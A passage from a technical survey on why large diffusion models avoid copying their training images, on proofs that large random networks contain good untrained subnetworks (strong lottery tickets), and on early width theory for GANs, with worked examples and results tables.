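To find the weights, note that training uses each of the N images equally often, and that the probability density of noise turning x_i into y is proportional to exp(−‖y − x_i‖²/2σ²). By Bayes' rule, the best output is

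f*(y) = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N, where w_i = exp(−‖y − x_i‖²/2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−‖y − x_j‖²/2σ²)

Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, give the same solution in terms of the score, which is (f*(y) − y)/σ². At high noise, the training images have nearly equal weights, and the output is a blurry average of them. As the noise shrinks, the nearest training image gets almost all the weight. Generation ends at low noise, so the final output is a training image.

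Suppose the "images" are single numbers and the training set consists of −1 and +1. The weight on +1 is 1/(1 + exp(−2y/σ²)), and the weighted average simplifies to

f*(y) = tanh(y/σ²)

With σ = 0.5 and a noisy value of 0.3, the weights on +1 and −1 are about 0.917 and 0.083, so the output is about 0.83. With σ = 0.1, the output is 1 to many decimal places. If the two training values, +1 and −1, are a small sample from values spread evenly between them, the correct output at σ = 0.1 is 0.3. A network that learned this smoother function would have a higher training loss but would generate new values.

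In *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize* (2023), Yoon, Choi and colleagues concluded from experiments that a diffusion model either memorises its training data or generalises, whereas a classifier can do both.

### How many images a network can copy

Most of these studies count a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. An image at distances of 4 and 15, for example, counts as a copy. Gu and colleagues adopted this rule from Yoon and colleagues because it matches what people see as copying. The rule can miss copies of a photograph that appears twice in the training set, since both versions are then equally close to the generated image.

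Gu and colleagues trained EDM, a widely used diffusion model, on CIFAR-10. With all 50,000 training images, they found no copies among 10,000 generated images at any point in training. They still found almost none with 10,000 training images, but copies appeared with 5,000 and 2,000. When they trained a model on 1,000 images for ten times the usual number of epochs, over 90% of the images it generated were copies.

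They then measured the largest training set on which at least 90% of a model's output is copies, always with the longer training:

| Network | Image size | Largest training set copied |
|---|---|---|
| Standard width (128 channels) | 32 × 32 | about 1,000 |
| 320 channels wide | 32 × 32 | about 5,000 |
| Six times as many blocks per resolution | 32 × 32 | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Standard width | 16 × 16 | just over 4,000 |
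| Standard width | 8 × 8 | about 8,000 |

Widening the network from 128 to 320 channels gave it about six times as many parameters, and it could copy about five times as many training images. Depth had a less regular effect. Going from two to six blocks per resolution increased copying, but going to twelve reduced it, although the deepest network had 138 million parameters. Very deep networks may have been harder to train.

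Copying also depends on how the training images are labeled. When Gu and colleagues gave the 50,000 images random labels and trained a model to generate images by label, more than 65% of its output was copies, up from none without the random labels. This is probably because each label covers only a small group of images, so the model in effect learns many small datasets.

### Two networks that learn the same function

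A model can avoid copying its training images without having learned the true distribution. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) used a stronger test than checking for copies. After removing near-duplicates from a set of celebrity faces, they split it into two parts with no images in common and trained a U-Net with 7.6 million parameters on each. They then gave both networks the same starting noise and compared the generated faces.

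With up to 100 training images each, the two networks reproduced their own training images, so their outputs differed. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training images with some parts distorted. With 100,000, the networks generated nearly identical faces, which didn't resemble the closest images in either training set. With that many images, each network also removed noise equally well from new faces and from its training faces.

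This is good evidence that the result didn't depend on which images each network was trained on. It doesn't show that the result was correct, because two networks with the same design could make the same mistakes. The experiment also can't distinguish a lack of capacity from other causes. The 100,000 faces contain at least 640 million pixel values, over 80 times the number of parameters, so these networks could not store them all.

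### Good images come before copies

In 2025, two groups independently found that large networks also generate new images if training stops early enough. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, used stochastic gradient descent with momentum to train U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 × 32 pixels. Throughout training, they measured FID against unseen faces and the share of generated images that were copies of training images.

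A network with 4 million parameters reached its best FID after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training images. Copies of training images began to appear after about 300 steps per training image, which is about 307,000 steps for 1,024 images and nearly 10 million for 32,768. The model trained on 1,024 images produced no copies at 190,000 steps, when its FID was 35.1. At 1.62 million steps, 47.2% of the images it generated were copies.

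To see how size matters, Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks of three widths W, with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. For a training set of n images, the two times followed

τ_gen ∝ 1/W  and  τ_mem ∝ n/W

τ_gen is the number of training steps a model needs to produce good images, and τ_mem is the number after which it starts copying training images. Doubling the width halves both, so a wider model starts copying sooner but also reaches good quality sooner. The ratio τ_mem/τ_gen depends only on the number of training images, n, and is about n/300 on the figures above. With 1,024 images, training can run about three times as long as it needs to before copying starts, and with 32,768 it can run about a hundred times as long. With fewer than about 300 images, the model starts copying before it produces good images, whatever its width.

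The effect of width may be partly due to the learning rate. Bonnaire and colleagues used the same rate for all three widths, and at a given rate a wider network changes more at each step. That could make a wide network learn and copy faster without making it more prone to copying.

### Why more data delays copying

Bonnaire and colleagues trained on small sets of 128 to 512 images and found that the time to copying grew in proportion to the number of images. They used the whole training set at every step, so each image appeared equally often in every run. The delay with larger sets therefore did not come from showing each image less often.

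They traced the delay to the training problem itself in a simple model that they could solve exactly. Its data are Gaussian noise in d dimensions, and its network has p hidden units with random, frozen weights, so training adjusts only the output weights. Training such a network is like filling many separate tanks, each at its own speed. The speeds are the eigenvalues of a matrix that records how strongly the hidden units respond together, and they fall into two groups. The fast group captures the overall shape of the data, and its learning time doesn't depend on n. The slow group captures the individual training examples. When p is much larger than n and the noise is low, its smallest eigenvalue is about v²p/n, where v is a constant set by the activation function and the noise level. The time to learn it is then proportional to

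(p/d) ÷ (v²p/n) = n/(v²d)

The number of hidden units p cancels out. In this model, more data delays copying, and extra size beyond that point makes no difference. This supports the idea that the wide U-Nets copied faster partly because of their learning rate, but a network with frozen features is very different from a U-Net.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, give a more general argument. To copy its training images, a model has to learn a sharp pull towards each one at low noise. Each of the n images makes up only 1/n of the training data, so the signal for its pull is weak and takes a time proportional to n to learn. They prove a lower bound on this time for networks that behave like kernel methods, whose features barely change during training. They measured the same proportionality in small networks whose features did change.

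### Half a billion parameters and no copies

Favero and colleagues also trained much larger networks, U-Nets with about 500 million parameters, on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Even the largest training set had only a tenth as many pixel values as the network had parameters. Training ran for 262,144 steps with Adam. The loss on unseen images first fell with the training loss, then rose, and copies of training images appeared from that point on. As before, the training time needed for copies to appear grew roughly in proportion to the number of images.

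By the end of training, between 1% and 100% of the generated images were copies, and the largest training set had the lowest share. The model trained on 16,384 images reached its best FID, 5.4, just as the two losses separated, when none of its images were copies. This is direct evidence against the idea that a diffusion model must be too small to store its training set to avoid copying it. The FID is slightly too favorable, because 16,384 of the 60,000 reference images were training images.

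They then repeated the two-network test with only 2,048 faces per network. The two networks generated nearly the same images for much of training and diverged only when they began copying their training images. However, the shared images weren't fully coherent faces, so both networks had only partly learned the distribution.

The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion on 8,192 images, and when they trained a 165-million-parameter text model on up to 1,024 passages from Wikipedia. The text model recovers hidden characters instead of removing Gaussian noise.

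Favero and colleagues and Marion and Wu (2026) agree that the time before copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, but they differ on whether it depends on the number of training steps or the number of images processed. Favero and colleagues found that in small networks the number of steps determines when copying begins, whether each step uses a few examples or all of them. Marion and Wu, in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, found that in U-Nets on CIFAR-10, doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before copying, so the number of images processed determined when it began. They used batches of 16 to 128, far smaller than the whole training set, which may explain the difference.

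### When a dataset is too small to stop in time

Stopping training early helps only if the model has learned enough by then. Favero and colleagues tested this by training networks with 400 to 700 million parameters on artificial strings, which let them check whether an output was valid. The strings came from a random grammar that expands each symbol into a pair of symbols and repeats this for several levels.

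A model needed about 4,096 examples to learn the rules of a three-level grammar. With 256 examples, it produced valid strings only by copying its training examples, but with 16,384 it produced new valid strings well before copying began. On a five-level grammar, with a tenth of the examples needed to learn the rules, the model learned the local rules but got the deepest two levels right only by copying. Stopping training before the copying began would have left strings that followed the local rules but were wrong overall, much like the incoherent faces.

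### Small networks copy less, but still copy parts

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, used a similar grammar to compare networks of different widths over very long training. They trained on 20,000 different strings of 16 symbols, out of more than 6 billion valid ones. Within 4,000 epochs, over 95% of the strings generated by a network of width 4,096, with 409 million parameters, were copies of training strings. For a network of width 256, the share barely reached 10% after 100,000 epochs.

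This is the clearest evidence that a small network can avoid copying whole examples almost regardless of how long it trains. Part of the gap may again come from the learning rate, which was the same for every width. The result is for strings, so the widths and epoch counts don't carry over to images.

The narrow network still copied parts of strings. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues measured this by comparing the share of a model's eight-symbol half-strings that appear in the training set with the share expected from fair sampling. If 40% of the half-strings appear there and fair sampling would give 25%, the score is (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.2. The narrow network scored above zero even though it produced few complete copies.

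The narrow network also overused the most common patterns and neglected rare ones, more and for longer than the wider networks did. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that when a small network begins copying, it reuses capacity that had supported rare patterns. They found a similar effect in two networks that generate faces, with 63 and 109 million parameters. The smaller one began copying later, but the period in which common features became more frequent in its faces lasted longer.

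### Three explanations and what they leave out

Marion and Wu grouped the explanations of why diffusion models generalise into three families, and tested some of the explanations' predictions by training U-Nets with 3 to 201 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. They distinguish novelty (the generated images aren't copies of training images) from fidelity (the images match the true distribution). For example, a model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity.

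The limited-capacity explanation is that a model generalises when it is too small to store its dataset. The experiments by Gu and colleagues and by Kadkhodaie and colleagues fit this explanation, and the narrow-network experiment on strings fits it best. Marion and Wu object that the networks used in practice are large enough to memorise, and that the theories usually wrongly assume training reaches the lowest possible loss. The ratio of model size to data also doesn't fully explain their own results, because increasing either one improved fidelity, although more data delayed copying and a larger model hastened it.

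The best-supported explanation based on the training process is that training stops before copying begins. Another, which Marion and Wu had helped develop, concerns the learning rate. The solution that copies is very sharp, meaning that a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply, and gradient descent with large steps can't settle there. Marion and Wu found that larger learning rates did improve the best fidelity, but the improvement came during training, and the theory describes only where training ends. The theory has the same gap for smaller batches, which also improved fidelity.

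A network's architecture biases it towards functions that suit images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their networks remove noise by keeping wave-like patterns that follow the outlines and smooth areas of an image. They tested this bias by scrambling the pixels of every face in the same way. Scrambling loses no information, so a perfect denoiser would do equally well, but the networks did much worse. The networks also kept wave-like patterns when trained on pictures of plain discs, where these patterns are unhelpful.

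The scrambling test is good evidence that architecture matters, but it doesn't explain when copying begins. The same U-Net generalises after 100,000 training steps and copies training images after a million. Marion and Wu didn't vary the architecture because they think it's difficult to compare designs fairly.

They conclude that the question of why large diffusion models don't copy is largely resolved. Copying takes training time proportional to the size of the dataset, and real training stops long before that. The open question is what a model learns before then, and why it is good. This conclusion fits most of the evidence above, but the experiments that show proportional scaling used at most 32,768 images, so applying it to datasets of millions is an extrapolation.

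Some of Marion and Wu's own results remain unclear. In one run with 2,048 images, FID fell, rose and fell again during training, while the training loss stayed low. This happened whether they compared the generated images with training images or with unseen ones, so overfitting can't explain it. They checked whether the network learned coarse and fine details at different times, but found no pattern, and similar runs on ImageNet didn't show the effect. FID was also nearly the same whichever real images they used as a reference, even when the model had begun to copy.

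### Does a diffusion model have to be small?

Size alone doesn't make a diffusion model copy its training images. A network with ten parameters per pixel value in its training set produced new images with a good FID when training stopped early enough. Marion and Wu's larger models reached better fidelity before copying began than their smaller ones, so choosing a small network to avoid copying would probably reduce image quality. These experiments used small images, and in most of them models of all sizes used the same learning rate, which may have exaggerated both effects.

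Stopping training early is enough only if the model generates good images before it starts copying the training images. If the dataset is too small for that, a smaller network delays the copying, but there are still too few images for the model to learn the distribution, and the remedy is more data. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, the smallest usable dataset was about the same size for all three network widths.

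An engineer can tell when to stop training by watching the loss on unseen images, which starts to rise before copies become common. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that the overuse of common patterns sometimes began close to the point where this loss separated from the loss on training images. If the model is saved only occasionally, a saved version could therefore already be past the stopping point.

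Stopping training at a good point for the average image may still be too late to prevent the model from copying some images. Gu and colleagues note that researchers had extracted a few training images from Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a vast dataset. Images that appear many times in the training set are especially easy to extract. Removing duplicates reduces copying but doesn't eliminate it. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that models also copy unique examples early in training if those examples consist of common parts.

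## Proofs that large random networks contain good subnetworks

A winning ticket still has to be trained, whereas a strong lottery ticket is a subnetwork of a random network that performs well with its weights left at their random values. Mathematicians have proved that almost every random network contains such subnetworks if it is large enough, and they know fairly precisely how large it must be. These are the firmest results about lottery tickets, but they don't prove the original hypothesis.

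### An untrained subnetwork that matched a trained ResNet-34

Zhou and colleagues had shown that a mask alone could bring a random network to 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues extended the idea to ImageNet with a search method called edge-popup:

1. Give a network random weights and freeze them. Give each weight a separate score.
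2. In each layer, keep a fixed share of the weights, those with the highest scores, and treat the rest as zero.
3. Run a batch of training images through this subnetwork and adjust all the scores, including those of the removed weights, to reduce the loss.
4. Return to step 2.

A tiny change in a score usually doesn't change which connections have the top scores, so the true gradient is zero. Edge-popup ignores this selection step when it computes gradients. Suppose a weight w connects unit u to unit v, z is the output of u, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v. The score then changes by −α g z w, where α is the learning rate. If z = 2, w = 0.5, g = −0.3 and α = 0.1, the score rises by 0.03, because more input to v would reduce the loss. The score of a removed connection that would have helped on many batches therefore rises until the connection returns to the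 subnetwork.

In these ImageNet results, each untrained subnetwork keeps 30% of its network's weights. Wide ResNet-50 is a ResNet-50 with more filters per layer.

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained | 25 million | 76.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained | 69 million | 78.1% |
| ResNet-50, untrained subnetwork | 7.6 million | 68.6% |
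| ResNet-101, untrained subnetwork | 13 million | 72.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, untrained subnetwork | 20.6 million | 73.3% |

The untrained subnetwork of Wide ResNet-50 was slightly smaller than ResNet-34 and equally accurate. Its weights were untrained, but edge-popup found it by learning 69 million scores with gradient descent over 100 passes through the training images. That is three times as many numbers as are adjusted in training ResNet-34. The subnetwork was also 4.8 percentage points less accurate than the full Wide ResNet-50 after ordinary training.

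The distribution of the random weights also affected accuracy. In the table, all the weights in a layer have the same size and differ only in sign. With ordinary Gaussian weights, the Wide ResNet-50 subnetwork reached only 67.95%.

On CIFAR-10, edge-popup worked best when it kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by the number of possible masks, which is largest when half the weights are kept. There are 184,756 ways to keep 10 weights out of 20, but only 190 ways to keep two. Wider networks also gave better subnetworks when the number of kept weights stayed the same, because the search had more weights to choose from. When a Conv-6 was wide enough, removing half its random weights left a subnetwork that matched the trained dense network.

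Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that a large enough random network always contains a subnetwork that performs as well as a trained network of the subnetwork's size. They argued that if each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good enough, the chance that all S subnetworks fail is about (1 − q)^S. With q = 1/1,000,000 and S = 10 million, that is about 0.00005. The calculation treats overlapping subnetworks as independent and doesn't show how wide the network has to be.

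### The first theorem

In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved the conjecture as a theorem about a "target" network F that the subnetwork has to imitate. F has l layers, d inputs and n ReLU units per layer, where relu(a) = max(a, 0). Each weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, so it cannot lengthen a vector, and each weight has an absolute value of at most 1/√m, where m is the number of inputs to its layer.

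Now take a random network G with 2l layers and weights drawn evenly from between −1 and 1. If the width of G is at least a certain polynomial in d, n, l, 1/ε and log(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ some mask turns G into a subnetwork G̃ for which

|G̃(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε for every input x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1

G̃ keeps about as many weights as F has, up to a constant factor.

The proof approximates each weight of F with random weights from G, using two hidden units per target weight. Because a random weight is close to its target only by chance, higher accuracy requires more random draws. For a target of width d, the required width of G is of order d⁵l²/ε², ignoring logarithms. Doubling the target's width multiplies this by 32, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by four. Ramanujan and colleagues had needed a network only about three times as large as the one they matched, so the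 theorem was far from explaining their experiment.

### Subset sums

A much smaller network is enough if several random weights can add up to approximately one target weight. Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the random weights are 0.62, −0.81, 0.15, 0.94 and −0.44. The nearest single weight is 0.15, which is off by 0.22. But 0.62 + 0.15 − 0.44 = 0.33, which is off by 0.04. Pruning can produce this sum by keeping those three weights and removing the other two.

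Every extra random number doubles the number of possible subset sums. Ten numbers between −1 and 1 have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subset sums, spread over a range about 5 wide, so the average gap between neighbouring sums is about 0.005. An eleventh number gives 2,048 sums and widens the range by only about 0.5, so the gap falls to about 0.0027. Twenty numbers give more than a million sums, with an average gap of about 0.00001. Without summing, it would take about 200,000 random numbers to get gaps this small.

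Subset sums aren't evenly spaced, so the averages alone don't prove that every target has a close sum. Lueker proved in 1998 that if X₁, …, X_n are drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1 and n ≥ C log(2/min{ε, δ}) for a certain constant C, then with probability at least 1 − δ every number between −½ and ½ is within ε of the sum of some subset.

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, applied Lueker's theorem to networks. To imitate multiplication by a weight w, they use a layer of hidden units between the input x and the output. A hidden unit with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b contributes b × relu(ax). For positive x, only units with positive a are active, and each contributes abx, so the mask keeps a subset of them whose products ab add up to about w. For negative x, it does the same with the units whose a is negative.

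Each layer of the target therefore takes two layers of the random network, so the random network has to be twice as deep. The outputs can share hidden units. Each hidden unit keeps its connection to a single input, and each output uses its own subset of the units, selected by pruning their outgoing connections. The number of hidden units therefore depends mainly on the number of inputs, not on the number of target weights.

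Pensia and colleagues' theorem covers all ReLU targets with l layers, widths d₀, …, d_l and spectral norms of at most 1. The random network has 2l layers with weights drawn evenly from between −1 and 1, and the extra hidden layer that helps to imitate target layer i has width

C d_{i−1} log(d_{i−1} d_i l / min{ε, δ})

With probability at least 1 − δ, this one random network contains, for every such target, a subnetwork whose output is within ε of the target's on all inputs of length at most 1. Only the mask differs between targets.

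Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, reached a logarithmic bound independently. They draw the random weights from a distribution concentrated near zero, with density proportional to 1/|w|. This supplies weights of every size, so that a sum can build up the target roughly as binary digits build up a number. For layer i of the target, with n_i units, the random network needs

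M_i = 16k′ (n_i n_{i−1} + ln(2lk′/δ)) hidden units, rounded up, where k′ = log_{3/2}(3w_max/ε_w)

Here w_max is the largest permitted target weight, and ε_w is the accuracy each weight needs to keep the whole output within ε. For a target with 10 layers of 100 units and ε = δ = 0.01, this comes to about 630 random units per target weight, compared with up to 2 × 10¹⁵ under Malach and colleagues' bound. The proof also works without the limit on spectral norms, but then requires about 2,450 units per weight.

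A logarithmic bound can still mean a very large random network. In this example, Orseau and colleagues' bound on the total number of weights is about 32 × 100 × k′ times the number in the target, where k′ is about 39. A target with 100,000 weights could therefore need a random network with about 12.5 billion. Pensia and colleagues' construction shares hidden units, which removes the factor of 100 and leaves about 32C times the target's weights, where C is an unspecified constant.

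### How much excess size is unavoidable

Pensia and colleagues also proved that no method could do much better. A network with P weights has 2^P possible masks, so pruning can produce at most 2^P functions. Matching every d × d matrix of spectral norm at most 1 to within ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^(d²) functions, because each of the matrix's d² entries can take about 1/ε distinguishable values. So P must be at least of order d² log(1/ε), which means a two-layer random network needs a width of order d log(1/ε). This holds for any distribution of random weights. The upper and lower bounds match only for networks of constant depth.

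This is a rare case in which excess size is provably necessary, but only because the weights can't change. Training can move a single weight to the right value, whereas a frozen network has to combine several random weights to get that value. The theorems therefore give the extra size needed when the weights aren't trained, not the size that ordinary training needs.

The ticket is also no smaller than the target network, and is sparse only relative to the larger random network that contains it. Pensia and colleagues took a trained digit classifier with 397,000 weights and replaced each weight with a sum of numbers chosen from a set of about 21 random ones. Accuracy stayed at 97.19%, but the replacement used 3.7 million random coefficients, more than nine times the original number of weights.

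### Convolutions, attention and low-precision weights

Later theorems covered more architectures. Liu and colleagues' survey of lottery ticket research describes a proof that pruning can make a random convolutional network imitate any convolutional network that is smaller by a logarithmic factor. Another proof reduces the depth the random network needs to imitate an L-layer network from 2L layers to L + 1, but requires it to be wider by a further logarithmic factor. A third covers equivariant networks, whose outputs change predictably when the input is, for example, rotated.

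Attention made these proofs harder to extend to transformers. Each attention head compares two positions x_i and x_j by multiplying one by a query matrix and the other by a key matrix, then taking the inner product. Pruning one random matrix can't approximate an arbitrary matrix of the same size. In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025), Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues observe that only the product of the query and key matrices affects the comparison. They treat that product as a single target matrix and the two random matrices as the two layers pruned to approximate it, so attention needs no extra depth. They do the same with the value and output matrices.

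The theorem requires a hidden dimension of order d log(H d^(3/2)) for the keys and values, where d is the input dimension and H is the number of heads. It extends to whole transformers without normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between steps. Standard diffusion transformers and language models have these layers, so the proof doesn't cover them. In experiments on artificial data, the error fell exponentially as the hidden dimension grew and stayed bounded as the input became longer.

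Real computers store weights with limited precision, so the possible values lie on a grid. Sums of grid values are also on the grid, so a subset can hit its target exactly. With a spacing of 0.25, for example, 0.75 − 0.25 gives exactly 0.5. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, proved a theorem that covers both exact and approximate matches. Let δ now be the grid spacing and Δ the permitted error of each sum, counted in grid steps. The random network has to be wider than the target by a factor of order

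log((1/δ + 1)/(Δ + 1))

With δ = 1/128 and base-2 logarithms, this is about 7 for exact matches and 4 for errors of up to seven steps. The probability of failure falls exponentially as the width grows, whereas in an earlier theorem for exact matches it fell only polynomially.

### Removing whole units

All the logarithmic bounds come from removing individual weights. Removing whole units saves more computation in practice, but Malach and colleagues showed that it is much weaker when the remaining weights stay frozen. In a two-layer network, choosing which random units to keep is only as powerful as leaving the hidden weights random and training the output weights. Earlier work had shown that networks trained this way can need exponentially many units to imitate a single ReLU unit, although those proofs relied on a target unit with a very large bias (a constant added to its input).

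Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026), in *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, proved a gap without any biases. They consider a random two-layer network with d inputs, Gaussian incoming weights and outgoing weights fixed at 1. If it has fewer than

min{c₀ d/ε, 2^(c₁ d)}

hidden units, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−Ω(d)) there is a single ReLU unit that no subset of the hidden units can match. Every subset misses it by at least a constant times ε at some input. The quantities c₀ and c₁ are constants, and Ω(d) stands for something that grows at least in proportion to d. When the outgoing weights are random as well, the bound is of order √d log(d)/ε.

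The reason is the shape of ReLU. A unit's output is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line, so its graph has one kink. A sum of kept units has a kink wherever any of them does, unless the kinks cancel. To approximate a single target unit, the kept units must have one kink within about ε of the target's, and all their other kinks must cancel, which is rarely possible with random units.

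If individual weights can be removed, a width of order d log(d/ε) is enough. Reducing the permitted error ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the width needed by 100 when removing units, but less than doubles it when removing weights. Errors build up from layer to layer, so a deep network needs a small ε in every layer, and removing units soon becomes impractical. Consistent with this, *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) proves that tickets with structured masks exist in polynomially oversized networks.

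The result doesn't count against early-bird tickets, which also lose whole channels, because those networks train after pruning and can correct the mismatch.

### The target network

The theorems assume a target network and show that pruning a wider random network can imitate it, but they don't show that a good target exists. Kumar and colleagues call the target "merely a proof artifact", since nobody knows it in practice. If a task needs a network 1,000 units wide, the random network has to be even wider. The theorems therefore can't show whether any task, including image generation, needs a large model.

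The target can be a generator as well as a classifier, if it has the required architecture and its inputs are bounded. This fits Yeo and colleagues' finding that strong tickets exist in generative models. But a subnetwork within ε of a generator also reproduces its faults, including any tendency to copy its training images.

### Finding the mask

The proofs show that a good mask exists, but there are too many masks to test them all. Malach and colleagues deduce from known results that no efficient method can find the best mask for every dataset, because such a method would also find the best small network, a problem researchers believe is intractable in the worst case. Efficient methods may still find good masks on real data. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* makes the same distinction for winning tickets, which researchers find in practice even though finding the right weights is hard in the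 worst case.

Edge-popup is such a search, but someone must choose beforehand what share of the weights each layer keeps. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, argue that this is its main weakness. A network with weight matrices of 10 × 20, 20 × 30 and 30 × 5 has only 950 weights, but 201 × 601 × 151, or over 18 million, possible combinations of these shares. No known rule predicts a good combination, and the best choice also depends on the initial random scores.

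Christopherson and colleagues give every weight a second, dummy score. Their method ranks a layer's real and dummy scores together and selects the top half, and a weight stays if its real score is selected. For example, if a layer has four weights and the top four scores include three real ones and one dummy, the layer keeps three weights. Training the scores therefore also determines how many weights each layer keeps. They prove that this procedure can represent every possible mask, but they do not prove that training will find a good one.

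The experiment used 5,000 training images from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and a network with three hidden layers of 256 units. Every mask below is applied to the same random weights, which are never trained, and the results are averages over three seeds.

| Method of choosing the mask | Sparsity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Double-scoring | 81.3% | 82.7% |
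| Double-scoring | 90% | 78.0% |
| Edge-popup | 90% | 77.7% |
| Edge-popup | 95% | 60.6% |
| Iterative magnitude pruning | 90% | 64.2% |
| GraSP | 90% | 11.3% |
| SNIP | 90% | 9.5% |
| Random pruning | 90% | 8.9% |

The two score-based methods perform equally well at 90% sparsity. Christopherson and colleagues compare them at the same requested sparsity, where double-scoring looks better but removed fewer weights. The table has no double-scoring result at 95% sparsity, where edge-popup collapses. The evidence that double-scoring needs less tuning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it finds better tickets.

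In the row for iterative magnitude pruning, the mask comes from a trained network but the weights are the untrained starting values, and the subnetwork still classifies 64% of images correctly. SNIP and GraSP, which choose their masks before training, do no better than guessing. So a mask from a trained network contains a good deal of information about the data by itself.

Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, replace the all-or-nothing choice to keep or remove each weight with a noisy gate between 0 and 1, which provides a usable gradient. A penalty on the expected number of open gates makes the network sparse. With frozen random weights, a Wide ResNet-50 reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 90.5% sparsity, while edge-popup reached the same accuracy at 50% sparsity. The sparser subnetwork still has about 6 million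 weights, whereas a trained ResNet-20 reaches about 92% with fewer than 300,000.

### Theory of tickets that train

The original hypothesis concerns a subnetwork that matches the dense network after both have trained. The strong-ticket theorems instead compare the subnetwork with a smaller target network, and the trained dense network may outperform every target small enough to fit inside it. Ramanujan and colleagues' best subnetwork, found in a random Wide ResNet-50, matched the accuracy of ResNet-34 but was less accurate than the Wide ResNet-50 after training. The theorems also keep the weights frozen, so they don't show how the subnetwork would train under gradient descent.

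In a linear model, which predicts a weighted sum of its input features, the effect of the starting weights depends on how many weights the model has. If the loss is the squared error and the model has fewer weights than independent training examples, the loss has a single lowest point, and gradient descent with small enough steps reaches it from any start. The mask determines how good that point is, and the starting weights affect only how long training takes. If the model has more weights than examples, many settings fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent ends at the one closest to where it started, so the starting weights affect the final model. A lucky start can therefore change the outcome only if the model has more weights than examples or if, as in a deep network, the loss has many low points.

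For deep networks, the survey by Liu and colleagues describes several partial theories:

- Paul and colleagues (2022) studied what the mask from iterative pruning tells the next round of training. They concluded that it marks out a region of possible weights that still contains a good solution in the same valley of the loss, and that gradient descent is robust enough to return to that valley after the weights are reset. This fits the finding that pruned subnetworks succeed when their training is stable.
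- Zhang and colleagues (2021) treat training as a dynamical system whose path settles onto a surface with far fewer dimensions than the network has weights. They identify the motion on this surface with the training of a pruned subnetwork.
- Sakamoto and Sato (2022) use PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. They found that a high initial learning rate leads to flatter solutions but worse tickets, and that the distance from the starting weights matters. This addresses the failure of the original experiments at standard learning rates, but it doesn't prove that tickets exist.

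*A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (ICLR 2026) comes closest to a proof. It uses the fact that the hidden units in a layer are interchangeable. Its main theorem is that a function of d interchangeable objects can in general be compressed into a function of polylog d objects (a power of log d), with an error that vanishes as d grows. Applied to a network, the theorem reduces the width to a power of its logarithm while preserving both the course and the result of training. If the power were two, a million units would shrink to about 190.

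The paper calls this the dynamical lottery ticket hypothesis. It is much closer to the original claim than the strong-ticket theorems are, because the small network is trained. But the guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't show how well a network of ordinary width would compress. The theorem is also about a compressed network, whereas the original hypothesis is about a mask that keeps some of the dense network's own starting weights. As of late 2026, no one seems to have proved that version for standard networks.

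## Theory of model size in generative models

A theory of model size for GANs must account for two networks that change at the same time and for a target that is a whole distribution of images, whereas the strong-ticket theorems involve neither training nor an opposing network. Researchers have proved results about simultaneous training and about learning distributions, but for models much simpler than those in use.

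### A convergence theorem for wide generators

Besides running experiments on width, Balaji and colleagues proved that a simple kind of GAN trains successfully if its generator is wide enough. The generator has one hidden layer:

G(z) = V relu(Wz)

It has d random inputs, k hidden units and m outputs (the pixel values). Training adjusts W, while V keeps its random starting values. The discriminator is linear, so it scores an image x by the weighted sum u · x, and a penalty of ½‖u‖² keeps its weights u small. With n training images and n random inputs, the objective is

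min over W, max over u: u · (x̄ − ḡ) − ½‖u‖²

where x̄ is the average training image and ḡ is the average generated image. Each step of this training method, gradient descent-ascent, moves u uphill with step size μ and W downhill with step size η.

For any given W, the best u is x̄ − ḡ, which leaves the generator with ½‖x̄ − ḡ‖² to minimise. The theorem requires a width of

k ≥ C m d⁴ (log d)³

for a certain constant C. Then, with high probability, the distance between the two averages after t steps is at most

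5 (1 − 10⁻⁵ η̄ μ)^t

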